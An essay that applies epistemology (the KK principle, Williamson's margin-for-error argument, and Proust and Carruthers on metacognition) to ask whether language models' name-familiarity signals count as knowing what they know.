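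The logician Jaakko Hintikka defended the KK principle in 1962. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*, his argument assumes that knowing $p$ requires conclusive evidence. Evidence for $p$ is conclusive if, once someone has it, no further inquiry could give them a reason to stop believing $p$. If someone's evidence left open the possibility that they don't know $p$, further inquiry could reveal that they don't. That would be a reason to stop believing $p$, so the evidence wouldn't be conclusive. Conclusive evidence must therefore rule out the possibility of not knowing, and anyone who has it can know that they know $p$.

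Hintikka claimed that knowing something implies knowing that one knows it, but only for an idealised concept of knowledge. He thought philosophers should avoid that concept because it requires evidence so conclusive that nothing would be left to discuss. Everyday knowledge is weaker, and young children and animals know many things without having the concept of knowledge. A language model doesn't meet Hintikka's standard either, since the way it stores Michael Jordan's sport doesn't guarantee that the stored sport is correct. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect that a model that knows Jordan's sport also knows that it does.

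### Williamson's argument against the principle

In 2000, the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that the principle fails even for people who pay close attention to their own minds. He considers someone who feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon, all while paying attention to how cold they feel. He divides the morning into moments $t_0, t_1, \dots, t_n$, a millisecond apart. Williamson assumes that knowledge needs a margin for error, meaning that a person knows something only if their belief would also be true in very similar cases. Neighbouring moments are very similar, so the argument runs as follows.

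1. If the person knows at $t_i$ that they feel cold, then they feel cold at $t_{i+1}$.
2. Suppose that whenever they feel cold, they know it.
3. Then if they feel cold at $t_i$, they also feel cold at $t_{i+1}$.
4. They feel cold at $t_0$, so by repeating step 3 one can show that they feel cold at noon, which is false.

Williamson keeps step 1 and rejects the supposition in step 2. He extends the reasoning to anything that one can gain or lose gradually, including knowledge. The language models that forget facts during training are a convenient example. Let $K_i$ mean that a model knows a certain fact after training step $i$, and $KK_i$ that it also knows that it knows it. Then

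$$KK_i \rightarrow K_{i+1} \;\;\text{(margin for error)}, \qquad K_i \rightarrow KK_i \;\;\text{(KK principle)}$$

Together these give $K_i \rightarrow K_{i+1}$, so a model that once knew the fact could never forget it.

Suppose a model counts as knowing a fact if its chance of answering correctly is at least 90%, and this chance falls by 0.01 percentage points at each step. A signal that matched the model's knowledge exactly would have to change when the chance fell from 90.00% to 89.99%, and no signal with any noise could do so reliably.

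Another version of the argument needs no gradual change. The minute hand of a distant clock points to 30, and someone looking at it can tell roughly, but not to the minute, where it points. If it pointed to 1, they wouldn't know that it doesn't point to 0, and they know this. They do know that it doesn't point to 0. By the KK principle, they know that they know this, so they can infer that the hand doesn't point to 1 either. The same reasoning rules out 2, then 3, and eventually 30, where the hand actually points.

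Critics have attacked both versions. Neta and Rohrbaugh imagine a person drinking pure water beside a lottery winner who would have poisoned it if she had lost. The drinker could easily have been wrong but seems to know that the water is pure, so perhaps knowledge doesn't need a margin for error. Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, argue that Williamson's contradiction depends on treating distinct forms of knowledge as the same.

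Williamson's argument has limited bearing on recognition signals. It targets the KK principle, the claim that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, and its counterexamples lie close to the boundary between knowing and not knowing. Michael Jordan is far from that boundary for any large model, so a model could know that it knows who he is even if the KK principle is false.

The principle also fits recognition poorly. It applies to one proposition at a time, while a signal at the end of a name has a single value for everything the model might know about that person. It also covers only what one does know. A model that declines to answer about Michael Batkin would be following a separate principle, that whoever doesn't know something knows that they don't ($\neg Kp \rightarrow K\neg Kp$). Claude violated this second principle when it credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he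 didn't write.

### An argument in four premises

A better way to decide the question is to ask whether the recognition signal is a first-person knowledge state, meaning a state that represents the system's own knowledge and that the system itself uses in that role. The case that it is one has four premises:

1. The signal carries information about what the model knows.
2. The model uses the signal to answer or decline.
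3. The signal represents the model's own knowledge, and not merely the entity's fame or the look of its name.
4. The model's access to the signal differs in kind from an external reader's.

### Information and use

The easiest premise to defend is that the familiarity signal carries information about what the model knows. Ferrando and colleagues' latents separate names according to the model's own answers, and Brzezinka cites a 2024 finding by Gottesman and Geva that probes on an entity's activations predict how accurately a model will answer questions about it. The best objection is that fame would give much the same predictions. But the signal could track fame and still carry information about what the model knows. Fame also doesn't account for everything, since in Bielik a rule that used a familiarity probe to decide when to decline did better than one that used page views alone.

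The effect of removing the dense direction in Gemma is the best support for the premise that the model uses the signal. The strongest objection is that the published latents had almost no effect at ordinary values, though a defender can reply that the signal may be spread over many latents. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li measure how much a model uses a feature by the larger of the removal and rescue shares. On this measure, the premise is fairly plausible for Gemma's dense direction and weak for Llama's.

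Something besides familiarity affects refusals. In Gemma-4-12B, Brzezinka could tell from late layers which obscure and invented athletes the model would decline to discuss, although the familiarity score from the middle layers barely predicted this. That doesn't refute the premise, because familiarity can affect refusals even if other factors do too.

### The fuel gauge and the distance counter

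The third premise is the hardest to assess. A thought experiment helps show what it requires. One car has a fuel gauge connected to a float in the tank. Another has a counter that resets to 40 litres whenever the driver fills up and subtracts one litre for every 15 kilometres driven. After 300 kilometres, both displays show 20 litres, and each driver uses the display to decide when to refuel.

One night a thief siphons 15 litres out of each tank. In the morning the gauge shows 5 litres and the counter still shows 20. The counter carried information about the fuel, and the driver used it, but its reading depended on the distance driven, not on what was in the tank.

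Most of the evidence suggests that a familiarity signal estimates knowledge indirectly, from how often a name appeared in training. That frequency is a good but imperfect guide to how much the model knows. The smallest Bielik model, for example, recognised famous athletes it couldn't reliably describe, as if its signal had been calibrated for a much larger model.

A defender of the premise can reasonably reply that the counter is still a fuel counter, because its makers installed it to show how much fuel is left. After the theft its reading is wrong, which makes sense only if the reading is about fuel. On this view, what a state represents depends on its job as well as on what it responds to. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat fine-tuning repurposed a mechanism that already existed in the base model. If so, fine-tuning may have given the signal the job of representing what the model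 knows.

Whether a familiarity signal represents what the model knows depends on how the developers chose their training examples. Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions that it had previously got wrong, which rewards refusals that match the model's own ignorance. Training a model to decline questions about obscure names would instead reward refusals that match obscurity. The activations could look the same in both cases, so one may also need the model's training history to say what the signal represents.

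### Erasing the facts

Suppose engineers erase every fact a model has stored about Ada Lovelace but leave its recognition signal intact. If a user then asks when she was born, the model confidently gives a wrong date, because her name still activates the signal that switches off refusal.

The signal could have represented knowledge even though it stayed high after the engineers' edit. A fuel gauge with a stuck float would also show a full tank after a theft, but it would still be a fuel gauge. The signal is like the stuck gauge if it normally depends on stored facts and the edit broke that connection, and like the counter if it never depended on them. If the signal fell as the model lost its facts about Lovelace during ordinary training, it would be working as a gauge.

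Now suppose the engineers keep all the facts and delete the familiarity signal instead. In a model that refuses by default, as Claude seems to, nothing would switch off the refusal, so the model would decline every question about Lovelace while still storing the answers. If storing a fact is enough to know it, the model would know when she was born without knowing that it knew, which Williamson thinks can happen to people.

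### How people judge what they know

The resemblance to the counter may not count against the model if people also judge their own knowledge from indirect cues. Psychologists have studied the feeling of knowing, the sense that one knows an answer one can't currently recall. In 1965 Joseph Hart asked students general-knowledge questions and, when they couldn't answer, asked whether they would recognise the right answer. On a later multiple-choice test, they did better on the questions whose answers they had expected to recognise. A natural explanation is that people can check whether something is in their memory before they retrieve it.

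Later experiments cast doubt on this. Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter (1992) showed people arithmetic problems and gave them less than a second to choose between remembering the answer and working it out. People tended to choose remembering when a problem used numbers they had practised with, even if the operation was different and they had never seen the answer. Their choice depended on how familiar the question was. Claude's mistake about Karpathy seems to have been similar.

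Asher Koriat (1993) found another cue. He had people memorise strings of letters and later recall as many as they could. The more letters they recalled, correct or not, the more strongly they felt that they knew the rest. In the same way, a model's strong association between Barack Obama and Chicago could wrongly register as knowledge of his birthplace.

The philosopher Joëlle Proust, in The Brains Blog's *How does metacognition work?*, concludes that people find out what they know from cues such as the familiarity of the question, the effort of searching and the amount of information that comes to mind, rather than by looking directly at their memory. Her conclusion provides the best reply to the objection that the recognition signal is only a cue. If a cue can't amount to self-knowledge, then much of what people take to be knowledge of their own memories isn't self-knowledge either.

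The parallel is limited because people can check a feeling of knowing by continuing to search their memory, and they often have several cues, whereas Ferrando and colleagues' latents depend only on the name.

### Proust and Carruthers on monitoring by cues

Philosophers disagree about whether monitoring by cues counts as knowing about oneself. Proust (2019) defines metacognition by its function, as a set of abilities that allow an individual to monitor and control its own cognitive activity. On her account, this need not involve any concept of oneself or of knowledge, so a model wouldn't need a thought like "I know who Jordan is" to monitor its recall.

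Her account does limit the relevant cues to those that come from the activity the task itself sets off. She cites recordings from rats, in which the strength and coherence of neural activity during a perceptual decision help predict whether the rat will decide correctly. She also cites the psychologist Robert Hampton's condition that the information controlling the behaviour must not be present in the stimulus.

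The signals researchers have found meet these standards to different degrees. A probe that detects invented names by their spelling fails Hampton's condition, because the spelling is in the prompt. The norm of a name's embedding, which Galeone and colleagues describe as available before any computation, can't reflect an attempt to recall anything. Claude's known-answer features are better candidates because features that represent Michael Jordan activate them, so they may depend on what the model has begun to retrieve. Brzezinka's dispersion measure resembles Proust's cues most closely, since it depends on how concentrated the activity is, regardless of what the activity is about. But Brzezinka measured it from outside the model, and nobody has shown that a model uses it.

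According to Proust, such cues become reliable through learning, as people and animals adjust their confidence when it turns out to be misplaced. A language model's weights don't normally change during use, so its threshold stays where training left it, even if users ask questions quite different from those in training. Proust also warns that people fall into illusion when they rely on these feelings to judge things the feelings can't predict.

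Carruthers (2017), in *Are epistemic emotions metacognitive?*, argues that feelings of knowing are not inherently about a person's own mind. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, make a similar argument about animals. When an animal seems to monitor its own uncertainty, they argue, its behaviour is better explained by a first-order estimate of risk, which is about the world and not about the animal's own mental states.

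On this view, the recognition signal would also be first-order. The model classifies Batkin's name as one that tends to lead to wrong answers, as an animal might classify a food as risky. To know that it doesn't know who Batkin is, the model would need a further state representing that it lacks this knowledge. Gemma 2 2B showed little sign of such a state. When asked whether it knew an entity, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names.

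Proust would answer that this demands too much. She points out that monkeys and rodents can predict whether their own judgments will be correct, although they can't reflect on their own minds as people do. Arango (2014) gives another reason not to rely on the model's reports. He rejects the assumption that knowledge, behaviour and experience always go together, and in Gemma the signal, the refusals and the reports diverge too. So the answers to "Are you sure you know...?" are evidence against the model having the kind of self-knowledge that Carruthers requires, but they don't show that it fails to monitor its recall.

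### Whether the model has special access

A defender of the fourth premise can point out that the model's later layers respond to the signal directly, while a researcher needs a trained probe to read it.

The objection is that even simple devices have this kind of access. In a thermostat, the heating switch responds directly to the temperature reading, yet nobody thinks a thermostat has special access to itself. If special access instead means having information that outsiders can't get, the model has none, because researchers with the weights can get all of it.

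The best reply is that access needn't be exclusive to be special. Suppose neuroscientists could scan a woman's brain and predict, as well as she can, which names she will remember. Her feeling of knowing would still be her own way of finding out. This reply is convincing, but it weakens the premise that the model has special access to the signal. If the model's access is special only because its later layers respond to the signal, the premise adds nothing to the claim that the model uses the signal.

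### If a reliable cue is enough

Externalists about knowledge would drop the fourth premise. In the best-known externalist theory, reliabilism, knowledge is roughly true belief that comes from a reliable process. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finding out whether the process is reliable takes empirical investigation, not introspection. Internalists hold that a person can tell by reflection whether their beliefs meet the conditions for knowledge, which is why they tend to accept the KK principle and externalists tend to reject it.

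A reliabilist can say that a model knows Jordan's sport because its recall is reliable, but that it needs a second reliable process to know that it knows. A model could have the first process without the second, so the KK principle, that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, fails as a general rule. But the recognition signal could be the second process, even if it tracks the model's knowledge only indirectly, as a distance counter tracks fuel. On an ordinary day, a driver can know from the counter how much fuel is left.

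The difficulty is deciding which questions the signal has to be reliable for. Answering whenever a name is familiar probably works well for questions about what somebody is famous for, such as Jordan's sport. It works badly for details such as relatives and birth dates, which LLaMA-3-8B often got wrong even for very popular people. The signal could be just as strong in both cases. A reliabilist would have to say that the model knows that it knows Jordan's sport, but is only guessing when it uses the same signal to judge that it knows his mother's name.

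The table shows what each view implies. An "internalist" here accepts all four premises as requirements and also holds that the model must be able to find out what it knows by reflection.

| View | Premise it drops | Is the recognition signal self-knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Internalist | None | No. The signal seems to track familiarity, and Gemma's reports hardly reflect it |
| Proust | That the signal must represent the model's knowledge as knowledge | Yes, in a basic form, if it depends on the activity of recall and the model uses it |
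| Carruthers | Special access, since he thinks people understand their own minds with the same abilities they use on others' | No. The signal is about the name, and the model would need a further state about its own knowledge |
| Reliabilist | Special access | Yes for names and questions where the signal is reliable, but not for Karpathy's papers |

All four views require the model to use the signal. Under them, a signal that has no effect on what the model does, as seemed to be the case in Qwen3-14B, isn't the model's knowledge of anything, however accurately a probe can read it.
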